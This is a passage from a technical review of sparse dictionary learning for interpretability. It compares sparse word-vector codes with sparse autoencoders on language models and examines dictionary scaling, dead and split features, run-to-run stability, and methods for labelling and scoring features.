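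| Nelson and colleagues, Pythia | 768 | 4,096 | 5.3 | 40 | 512 million |

The active counts for Faruqui and colleagues come from the percentages of zeros they report. For Subramanian and colleagues, 150 is a rough upper limit based on their 0.15 threshold for average activity, assuming active features have values near 1.

Expansion factors in the older and newer work overlap. Nelson and colleagues used 5.3 in 2026, about half the factor of the 2015 GloVe codes. The amount of data per feature differs much more. Subramanian and colleagues had 17 word vectors per feature, while Nelson and colleagues had 125,000 activations. Yun and colleagues trained on 40 million BERT activations, but sources give different sizes for their dictionary.

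### What "sparse" meant

Any 300 linearly independent directions can rebuild a 300-dimensional vector exactly, so with 270 active features the sparsity penalty saved only about 30 coefficients. Faruqui and colleagues tried dictionaries of 10 and 20 times the input length and three values of λ, and kept the best performer that had at least 90% zeros. This rule allowed up to 300 active features in a dictionary of 3,000 and up to 600 in a dictionary of 6,000.

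The multilingual codes have 67 active features, more than the 48 numbers in each original vector, so the optimiser probably stopped before reaching the best codes. Some weighted combination of 67 directions in a 48-dimensional space must add up to zero, so adding a multiple of it to the code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With the right sign and size, that multiple brings a coefficient to zero without raising the L1 penalty. Repeating the step gives an equally accurate code with at most 48 active features.

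The global-context codes look much sparser, with 98% zeros and about 10 active features per word. But Faruqui and colleagues also report that three animal words share 102 active features in these codes. The figure of 10 is therefore doubtful, because both figures can be right only if the animal words have at least ten times as many active features as the average word.

Sparsity also determines how specific a feature can be. If 9% of the entries in the GloVe codes are non-zero, the average feature is active on 9% of the vocabulary, or 9,000 words out of 100,000. A concept such as clothing covers far fewer words. A feature's top words may share a meaning, but most of the words that activate it cannot be examples of that meaning, so a word's 270 active features cannot be read as 270 concepts that apply to it.

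In the million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features are active per token, so the average feature is active on less than one token in 3,500. In the largest dictionary, the average feature is active on less than one token in 110,000. A feature that rare can represent something as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the active features come much closer to being a list of concepts.

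The list of active features is still incomplete and too long to read at a glance. Templeton and colleagues report that the reconstructions explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained. Weak activations are also less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

It helps to rank the features by their effect on the output rather than by their average activation. In one example, the model must complete "John feels" after a text saying that John wants to be alone. The two features that most favoured "sad" over "happy" represent a wish to be alone and sadness. Ranking by average activation also put features for "be" and for the word "alone" near the top.

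Among the word vector studies in the table, only Arora and colleagues' study produced feature lists short enough to read in full, because it directly limited the number of active features.

### Why dictionaries grew

The fixed vocabulary of a static embedding table limits how large a useful dictionary can be. Once there are as many features as words, each word can have its own direction, and every vector has an exact code with one active feature, so the dictionary explains nothing about the vectors. The largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues would exceed that size for a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem for activations, where only an infinitely wide dictionary would reach that point.

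Faruqui and colleagues tested dictionaries from 1 to 20 times the length of the GloVe vectors. Average performance rose until the dictionary was 10 times the vector length, then began to fall. Their tests were mostly word similarity and text classification, which do not measure how many concepts a dictionary covers.

Researchers who want to cover rare concepts have a reason to train larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues tested coverage by giving Claude 3 Sonnet prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active features on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description specifically named the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

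*Scaling Monosemanticity* measured how coverage depends on frequency, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. In each of its three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features in use, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion features in use to have an even chance of including a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

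The frequencies are approximate because they come from searching the text for each name, and a search for the element lead also finds the verb. A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed amount of compute allows either many features trained briefly or fewer trained for longer. Templeton and colleagues trained many small autoencoders to find the combination with the lowest training loss at each compute budget. As the budget increased, the lowest loss fell roughly as a power of compute, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so each feature got less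 data. They call the loss a useful proxy for quality but have little confidence that it is the best one.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error that GPT-4 autoencoders reach when they train until the error stops improving. With m features, k of them active, it is

L(m, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k · ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is what a constant prediction of the average activation would give. The formula gives these values:

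| Active features k | Error with 1 million features | Error with 16 million features | Second term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Allowing four times as many active features lowers the error more than making the dictionary sixteen times larger. The formula's second term does not depend on the dictionary size m, so a larger dictionary does not reduce it. Gao and colleagues suggest that this term may reflect noise or structure that sparse sums do not capture well. The term describes the trend over the sizes they trained and is not an absolute limit, because an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation.

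### Dead features

A dead feature is never active. If a feature's score in a ReLU encoder is negative on every activation, its coefficient is always zero. The training loss then provides no gradient to change the feature's weights, so it usually stays dead.

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in the million-feature dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

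This definition works poorly for large dictionaries. A correct feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of being active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so it would usually count as dead. Some of the 65% may be such rare features, but most are probably the result of training failures, because changes to training greatly reduce the share of dead features.

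At four points early in training, Bricken and colleagues reset dead features, meaning those that had been inactive for 12,500 steps. They replaced each one's direction with a randomly drawn activation, favouring activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They also gave each reset feature small encoder weights so that it would at first be active only weakly and only on similar inputs.

Of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 were not active on any of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of these 292 were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues consider them an artifact of training.

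Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead features in two ways. They started the encoder weights as a copy of the dictionary, so each feature initially scores highest on inputs that resemble its own direction. They also added a second loss term that trains the dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In their tests, up to 90% of features died without such measures. Only 7% died in their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, which used both. That left about 15.6 million working features, more than in the Claude dictionary, which had twice as many features in total.

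### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, several specific features often replace one general feature. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three features, one responds to letters and another to digits. This split reflects the model's tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single-digit token cannot start with a digit. The digit feature therefore gives digits less weight when predicting the next token. The third feature is active on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues, who had not been looking for any of these distinctions, noticed this because one of the feature's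 top tokens decodes to six spaces.

Features from a small dictionary can split and then merge with parts of others in a larger one, so splitting does not always form a tree. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the million-feature dictionary corresponds to two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. Larger dictionaries also add concepts. The 4-million and 34-million dictionaries have earthquake features near San Francisco with no counterpart in the smallest.

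Sparsity encourages absorption, in which a more specific feature suppresses a general one. Suppose one direction means "begins with a" and a perpendicular one means "begins with as", and both have length 1. Reconstructing an input that contains both at strength 1 takes two active features and gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single direction of length 1 halfway between them reconstructs the same input with a coefficient of 1.41, which lowers the penalty but leaves the "begins with a" feature inactive on this input.

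Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, observed this in autoencoders for text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. They then measured how often features for the prefix "a" and its two-letter extensions were active on the inputs they should cover:

| Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
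|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a", 512 features | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| "a", 2,048 features | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| "ab", 2,048 features | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| "ap", 2,048 features | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| "as", 2,048 features | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The directions of the three specific features also contain part of the general "a" direction, as the example predicts. The general "a" feature recovered in the largest dictionaries. The drop at intermediate sizes disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. If so, some of the splitting that seemed to result from dictionary size comes from the choice of k or λ.

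### How many vectors a dictionary needs

A theoretical result by Jung and colleagues (2016), which Valentin and colleagues summarise, gives a lower bound on the number of vectors N that any method needs to learn the dictionary. Up to a constant factor,

N ≥ m² / SNR

where m is the number of features and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the non-zero coefficients divided by the variance of the part of each vector that the dictionary leaves unexplained. The result assumes that both follow Gaussian distributions. Doubling the number of features then quadruples the minimum amount of data.

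Two other rules predict slower growth. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a feature must appear a fixed number of times during training before the autoencoder learns it, the data needed grows in proportion to m. Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens training took until the error stopped improving, and found that this number grew roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and m^0.65 for GPT-4.

From 3,000 features to 33.5 million is a factor of about 11,200. If 100,000 word vectors were just enough for 3,000 features, the rules would require the following for the larger dictionary:

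| Rule | Growth in data | Vectors for 33.5 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Square of m | 125 million times | 12.5 trillion |
| In proportion to m | 11,200 times | 1.1 billion |
| m^0.65 | 430 times | 43 million |

The quadratic figure is over 300 times the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. It is not a forecast, because 100,000 is an assumed starting point and the calculation assumes the same signal-to-noise ratio for word vectors and the activations of a large model. The Gaussian assumption is also a rough fit at best, because coefficients in a real autoencoder are non-negative and some features are far more common than others.

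The rules also measure different things. The bound concerns identifying the dictionary, whereas the error can stop improving while many features are still wrong. Gao and colleagues add that the number of training tokens cannot grow more slowly than m indefinitely, because the number each feature learns from would approach zero.

The bound gives reason to doubt even small dictionaries. Valentin and colleagues used 2.6 million activations to learn 4,096 features, fewer than the 16.8 million that 4,096 squared gives. Unless the constant is small or the signal is strong, that is not enough data to determine the dictionary, although its benchmark scores were competitive.

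### Whether two runs find the same features

If the data do not determine the dictionary, two training runs on the same activations should find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn different features. Song and colleagues (2025) argued that TopK dictionaries are stable across runs when compared by the cosine similarity of their directions.

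Nelson and colleagues explain how both can be partly right. In their Pythia-160M runs, matched directions from two TopK dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, which is an angle of about 36 degrees. The overlap between the active features was 0.40, meaning that two runs shared about 23 of the 40 active features for a typical token. With signed features, the similarity was 0.87 and the runs shared about 31 of the 40.

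Nelson and colleagues also prove that even identical dictionaries can have different codes with the same reconstruction error. The earlier dictionary of east, north and north-east is an example. Stable directions are therefore not enough to determine which concepts are present in a particular text.

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two transformers trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each feature in one dictionary, they found the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Comparing features across two transformers is a harder test than retraining an autoencoder on one model, but the scoring is more lenient because several features can share the same best match.

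Peng and colleagues tested whether features are stable across dictionary sizes by checking whether those in a 4,096-feature dictionary have a match in every larger one. When a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 73% of the directions had one for one embedding model and 69% for the other. When they matched features by activity instead, the figures were 60% and 66%. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance.

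A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a match can be quite loose. A cosine that high is still far above chance, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

### Whether larger dictionaries find more concepts

Bricken and colleagues write that "scale really matters" because more training data made their features look sharper and easier to interpret. A sceptic can answer that a larger dictionary only divides the same activations more finely, and that the divisions depend on the random seed, the dictionary size and the sparsity setting. Lower reconstruction error does not resolve this disagreement. Gao and colleagues say it is unfair to compare error between dictionaries of different sizes, since more features make a low error easier to reach.

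Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that larger dictionaries help capture rare concepts. As the number of working features grows, the frequency at which a concept gets its own feature falls in a regular way. Dividing concepts arbitrarily would not obviously produce that pattern. The base64 features also correspond to real differences in what the model predicts next.

Peng and colleagues offer a theory that fits these results. They assume that every activation is an exact sparse sum of "atomic" features, and prove that a well-trained dictionary with the right sparsity recovers the most common ones first. A dictionary of size m is certain to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered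 grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 32 times larger is certain to recover about 5.7 times as many. Their simulations recovered a much larger share than the proof guarantees.

The experiments support the theory but do not rule out the sceptic's view. Roughly 30% of the small dictionary's directions had no match in at least one larger dictionary, and the results come from text-embedding models, whose vectors summarise a whole text. The choice of k also affected which features appeared. The number of features in a dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts in the model, even if many of the features are real.

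Adding training data and adding features are separate ways to scale. If other groups can reproduce BeFOND's results, its small training set weakens the case for more data. The tests of dictionary size so far are strongest for common features, which need large dictionaries least. Peng and colleagues found that these features are the most likely to persist from one dictionary to another. Researchers build dictionaries of millions of features to capture rare ones, but the stability tests described here stop at 131,072 features.

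## Naming the features: human judges and language models

Training a dictionary produces numbered directions, called features, without meanings. Interpreting a feature involves three tasks, which papers often merge into one score. The first is to look at what activates the feature and write a label, such as "currency symbols". The second is to test whether the label predicts when the feature is active. The third is to judge whether the feature's examples belong together, which doesn't require a label.

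A feature can be coherent even if its label is wrong, as when a feature that is active on "$", "£" and "€" is labeled "dollar signs". Even a correct label does not show that the network uses the feature, which researchers test by intervening on the model.

### Labels from people and from existing words

Zhang et al. and Yun et al. wrote their labels by hand after reading the examples that activated each feature most strongly. Yun et al. also checked a few labels against part-of-speech tags and against edited sentences. At one minute per feature, labelling the 16 million features of the GPT-4 dictionary by hand would take one person about 130 years of full-time work.

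*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) needs no separate labelling step. It uses 3,000 existing word vectors as the dictionary instead of learning one, so every feature starts with a word attached. It computes the codes with FISTA. Templeton picked the 3,000 from about 11,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, favouring words that resemble many others but differ from those already in the dictionary. Adly Templeton, the only author, is also the first author of the Claude 3 Sonnet study.

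Templeton added 11 grammatical directions, such as the average vector of all nouns, because grammar otherwise leaked into the word features. One randomly chosen code reads, leaving out the grammatical terms and the smaller ones:

carbon ≈ 0.79 · nitrogen + 0.30 · fossil + 0.13 · wood + 0.11 · global + 0.10 · atoms

The average code has 20 non-zero entries, so a person can read all of it. But the word that supplies a feature's direction may describe that feature poorly. The top words on the feature "shall" are "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", and Templeton concludes that it tracks a formal, somewhat archaic tone. There are 2,999 other features available to explain each word, so this one probably ends up covering words that no other direction fits better. Someone still has to read those words to find out what the feature does.

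### Word intrusion

In 2009, Chang and colleagues proposed a test of coherence for topic models, which are programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. A judge sees a topic's highest-ranking words shuffled with an intruder, a word that ranks low on that topic. If the topic is coherent, the judge can spot the intruder. Most of the word vector studies described here test a feature instead of a topic and show four top words and one intruder, so a random guess is right 20% of the time.

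Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used this word intrusion test on sparse word vectors in 2012, and Faruqui and colleagues did the same in 2015. One of their items was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", in which "identity" is the intruder. They took each intruder from the bottom half of the feature's ranking and required it to be in the top 10% on some other feature, so that judges couldn't succeed just by picking the word that looked rare or odd.

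They tested 25 dimensions from each of four sets of word vectors, before and after sparse coding. That made 100 items per condition, and three judges answered all of them:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average accuracy | Agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense vectors | 61% | 53% | 56% | 57% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Sparse vectors | 71% | 70% | 72% | 71% | 77% | 0.45 |

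The paper's text describes the rise from 57% to 71% as a rise in agreement between judges, but its table lists these figures as accuracy. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%. The gain in accuracy is fairly convincing for such a small test, since the lowest score on the sparse vectors is nine points above the highest score on the dense ones.

The gain in agreement adds little. Fleiss' κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and the values in the table fit a calculation in which two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two judges who are each right 57% of the time agree in this sense on 0.57² + 0.43² = 51% of items by chance, which gives

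κ = (0.70 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.39

At 71% accuracy, chance agreement is 59% and κ is about 0.44, so most of the rise in agreement follows from the rise in accuracy.

Faruqui and colleagues chose the dimensions whose values vary most across the vocabulary, so their result may not hold for a typical dimension. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing features at random. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, they compared SPINE with the method of Faruqui and colleagues, using both GloVe and word2vec as input. They tested 300 of the 1,000 features in each of these four conditions, with six questions per task, and ran similar tests on the original GloVe and word2vec dimensions.

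Templeton also tested random features on Mechanical Turk, with three workers per question. The workers found the intruder 31% of the time for the original FastText vectors, 77% for codes from the method of Faruqui and colleagues, and 80% for the new codes. The confidence intervals of the last two results overlap, so using real words as directions made the features at most slightly more coherent. When the workers also saw the feature's word as a hint, accuracy on the new codes rose to 84%, a barely significant gain (p = 0.04). This comparison tests the labels, because the hint can help only if it adds something to what the other words show.

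The dense vectors scored 57% in one study and 31% in the other. The studies used different word vectors, and Templeton drew dimensions at random and did not require the intruder to rank high on another feature. An intrusion score therefore means little outside its own experiment, and it is more useful to compare two methods that the same judges assessed in the same way. In both studies the sparse codes scored clearly higher than the dense vectors.

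Researchers who study word vectors still rely on the word intrusion test. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto evaluation of interpretability and applies it to a new SPINE model and a competing method, SINr-NR, with 200 sampled dimensions. One item contains the French words for "suffrage", "ballot box", "legislative" and "sealing". Judges found the intruders about equally well for both methods.

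### Labels from a language model

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method that uses language models both to write labels for neurons and to check them. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues applied it to the features of Pythia-70M in the same year. For each feature, they went through four steps:

1. They ran Pythia on 64-token passages from 50,000 web documents and recorded the feature's activity on every token.
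2. They took the 20 passages with the highest average activity and showed five of them to GPT-4, together with the activity on each token. GPT-4 wrote a label.
3. They gave the label to GPT-3.5 with ten other passages, five of them strongly activating and five random, and asked it to predict the activity on every token.
4. They computed the correlation between the predicted and the true activity.

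The last two steps are known as simulation because GPT-3.5 predicts the feature's activity from its description. For one feature, GPT-4 wrote "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data", and the label scored 0.38. One of the passages where this feature is most active lists prices of £5.99, €6.99 and $9.99. Its activity is about 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$", and zero on the other eleven tokens in that part of the passage.

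A simulator that applied the label literally would predict 10 on "$" and 0 everywhere else, which gives a correlation of 0.55 with the true activity over these 14 tokens. If the label were "currency symbols", the simulator would predict 10 on all three signs and the correlation would be 0.98, even though the feature is the same. A low simulation score alone therefore does not show whether the feature is incoherent, the label is bad or the simulator is weak.

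High scores can also be misleading. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues found that raw coordinates of Pythia's residual stream scored as well as the learned features, although these coordinates should have no special meaning. Some coordinates had high values throughout passages full of numbers, so a label like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to distinguish the five strongly activating passages from the five random ones. This produced a good correlation without predicting any variation from token to token within a passage. When the researchers scored the two sets of passages separately, the learned features beat every baseline on both.

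### Human ratings beside automated ones

Bricken and colleagues write that they trust no metric more than human judgment, so they ran human tests as well as tests with language models. Co-author Adam Jermyn rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. His rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the feature makes more likely.

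To avoid judging features only by their strongest examples, *Towards Monosemanticity* divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum activity into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn rated examples from each interval separately. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that a feature was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. Ratings from one blinded rater who is also an author are limited evidence, but the gap is very large.

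For the automated test, Claude wrote the labels and then used them to predict activity on 540 unseen tokens per feature, half of them from passages spread across the activity range. It predicted features much better than neurons. A separate test gave Claude the same labels and asked whether the feature makes a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is stricter than predicting activity because Claude wrote the labels only from text that activates the feature, without seeing the feature's effects.

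For a few features, Bricken and colleagues replaced the judge with a program. For a feature they had labelled "DNA sequences", they wrote a formula for how much more likely a string is to occur in DNA, written in the letters A, T, C and G, than in ordinary text. The formula's output, reduced to yes or no, had a correlation of 0.8 with the feature's activity. The corresponding correlation was 0.55 for a Hebrew feature and 0.38 for a base64 feature.

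The lower figures may reflect flaws in the formulas rather than wrong labels. Bricken and colleagues think the base64 formula is too broad because it also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature. They also checked a sample of cases where the DNA formula and the DNA feature disagreed, and the feature was right in all but two. For example, the formula misses "TGG AGT" because of the space.

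### Rubrics, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because a large model must make a prediction for every feature on every token. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000, or 12.5 to 25 cents per feature. At those prices, simulating the 34-million-feature dictionary of Templeton and colleagues on one such text would cost about $4 million to $8 million.

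Templeton and colleagues used a simpler score beside simulation. They gave Claude 3 Opus a feature's label and a passage with the activating text highlighted, and asked for a rating:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the text around it |
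| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features chosen for their simple interpretations, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The strongest activations all fitted the labels closely. The paper also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features more specific and easier to predict on average.

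This rubric measures specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature is active) but not sensitivity (whether the feature is active when the concept is present). A label that is too broad can therefore score well. For example, the label "prices" would fit almost every "$" or "£" that the currency feature highlights, although the feature is inactive on the numbers in a price. Templeton and colleagues report that they had difficulty measuring sensitivity at scale, partly because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature on each sentence.

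Templeton and colleagues tested some labels by hand, much as Yun and colleagues had with edited sentences. One feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python function. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It was active on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so it was not limited to typos. They settled on the label "errors in code" and suspect that other features represent other kinds of errors. Each test could have refuted the current label, and two did, but someone has to spend time designing such tests for every feature.

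Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe two automated tests that they introduced with colleagues in 2024. In detection, a model reads a label and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, one token in the passage is highlighted, and the model decides whether the feature is active on that token. Both tests take less compute than those that need a number for every token, because the model gives only one yes-or-no answer per passage.

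Given the label "dollar signs", a model doing detection would correctly accept the passage with the three prices, because it contains a dollar sign, but would wrongly reject a passage with prices only in pounds. Fuzzing would also expose the label's error in the first passage if the highlighted token were "£". With the label "prices", detection would mostly succeed, because random passages rarely contain prices. Fuzzing would catch the error only if some highlighted tokens were price numbers on which the feature is inactive. So the choice of negative examples largely determines whether these tests can distinguish a broad label from an exact one.

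### Strong and weak activations

In a word intrusion test, judges see only the top few words of a feature. The average feature in the GloVe codes of Faruqui and colleagues is active on about 9,000 of 100,000 words, so a test that shows four of them leaves the other 8,996 unchecked. Bricken and colleagues point out that many neurons with several unrelated meanings seem to have only one if a judge looks at just the strongest examples.

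The same thing happens to a lesser degree with sparse autoencoder features. Bricken and colleagues found that strong activations fit the label better than weak ones. They suggest that a learned direction may be slightly misaligned with the right one, which would make the feature behave inconsistently when it is weakly active. Templeton and colleagues list other possible causes, including interference between overlapping features and slightly inaccurate labels. They add that weak activations matter less because the strongest ones have the most effect on the model's output.

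Even so, a score from top examples alone overstates how much of a feature's behaviour people understand. The overstatement would be smaller for a dictionary whose features have fewer, stronger activations than for one whose features are each weakly active on a tenth of the vocabulary. Comparing old and new sparse codes therefore puts the new ones at a disadvantage when the new tests sample the full range of activations.

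### Intruder detection with passages

Paulo and Belrose object to judging features through written labels because the score then depends on the prompt and on the model that writes the label, and because the method assumes that every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits in a short sentence. They went back to the intruder test. Their paper credits Chang and colleagues and cites SPINE as an application to word vectors, but does not cite Murphy, Faruqui and colleagues or *Word Equations*.

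The test had to change because a feature of a language model is active on tokens in context, often on several neighbouring ones. A judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four contain tokens that activate the feature, which are highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and random tokens in it are highlighted. The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the feature's activity range, so a feature's score covers weak as well as strong examples.

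Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active features on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They answered the questions themselves for 56 features and gave the same test to several language models. The results look similar to those of the word studies, although the designs differ too much for a direct comparison:

| Study | What the judge sees | Dense vectors | Sparse features |
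|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | top four words of high-variance dimensions | 57% | 71% |
| Templeton | top four words of random dimensions | 31% | 77% to 80%, or 84% with the label |
| Paulo and Belrose | four passages of similar activity | no comparison | 65% on average, 78% for the strongest tenth |

A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still clearly above the 20% expected from guessing, and the most interpretable features stayed above 75%.

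Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, which is high given that people answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature. With 15 questions and a true accuracy of 65%, chance alone typically shifts a feature's score by about 12 points. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. Model size matters, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.64.

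The features were usually more interpretable to people than to the models. Paulo and Belrose see this as good news because it suggests that the models are not succeeding by using complicated patterns that people cannot see.

On the same 56 features, fuzzing scores correlated at 0.69 with the human intruder scores, and detection scores at 0.50. A correlation of 0.50 means that one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, and with 56 features the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. Some mismatch is expected, because the human scores measure coherence while detection also depends on the label. Even so, a detection score is a poor substitute for asking people whether a feature makes sense. Paulo and Belrose also tried a much faster method that uses a small text-embedding model to check whether activating passages resemble each other. Its scores correlated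 at 0.48 with the human scores.

In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activity range. If features were simply on or off and had one meaning, a judge could only guess which passage it was. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four of the strongest ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Strong and weak activations of many features therefore differ in content, and a label written from the strong ones may not fit the weak ones.

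A more demanding test of labels is to compute every feature's activity from its label and put the results back into the model. Bricken and colleagues had this test in mind when they estimated the cost of simulation. Paulo and Belrose have since tried it and report mostly negative results. Evidently, labels can score well individually, on average, and still be unable to replace the features as a set.

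### Randomly initialised transformers

A score that measures what a model has learned should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

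- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings, the static vectors at the model's input
- the model as it was before training started
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token it read, even when the same token occurred twice

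For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 random features and scored them by fuzzing. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained model's, and only the control scored near chance. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found features the model learned.

A possible explanation, based on the control, is that a transformer with random weights still gives each token a consistent starting vector, which allows a feature to be active on every "left". Such a feature is easy to describe and predict, whatever the rest of the network does. In the control, the same token has no consistent vector, so these features cannot form.

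Heap and colleagues also show why random layers need not destroy sparse structure. If an activation is a sparse sum plus noise, x = Da + e, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)a + We

This is again a sparse sum, with the same code a and a new dictionary WD. A real layer also applies a non-linear function, but its output still looked sparse in simulations with artificial data. In a similar experiment, passing GloVe vectors through a small random network made them easier to reconstruct with sparse codes.

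Several findings limit the conclusion. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random versions of the smaller models, and they note that Bricken and colleagues had found one for a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model and trained an autoencoder on it. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The rest were active on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts like code, and the researchers could not interpret them sensibly. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extract much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts may not be sparse in the way language concepts are.

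The features of trained and random models also differ in ways the scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but in the random models it was usually lower and did not grow. So they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, and they recommend reporting a random baseline and a measure of abstractness with the usual scores. Their experiments cover one family of models and one labelling model.

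O'Neill and colleagues found that features from an MLP encoder are easier to describe than those from a one-layer encoder, based on F1 scores. The MLP features could be better, or more of them could respond to single tokens. We can't tell which from the F1 scores without also measuring how each feature's activations are spread over tokens.

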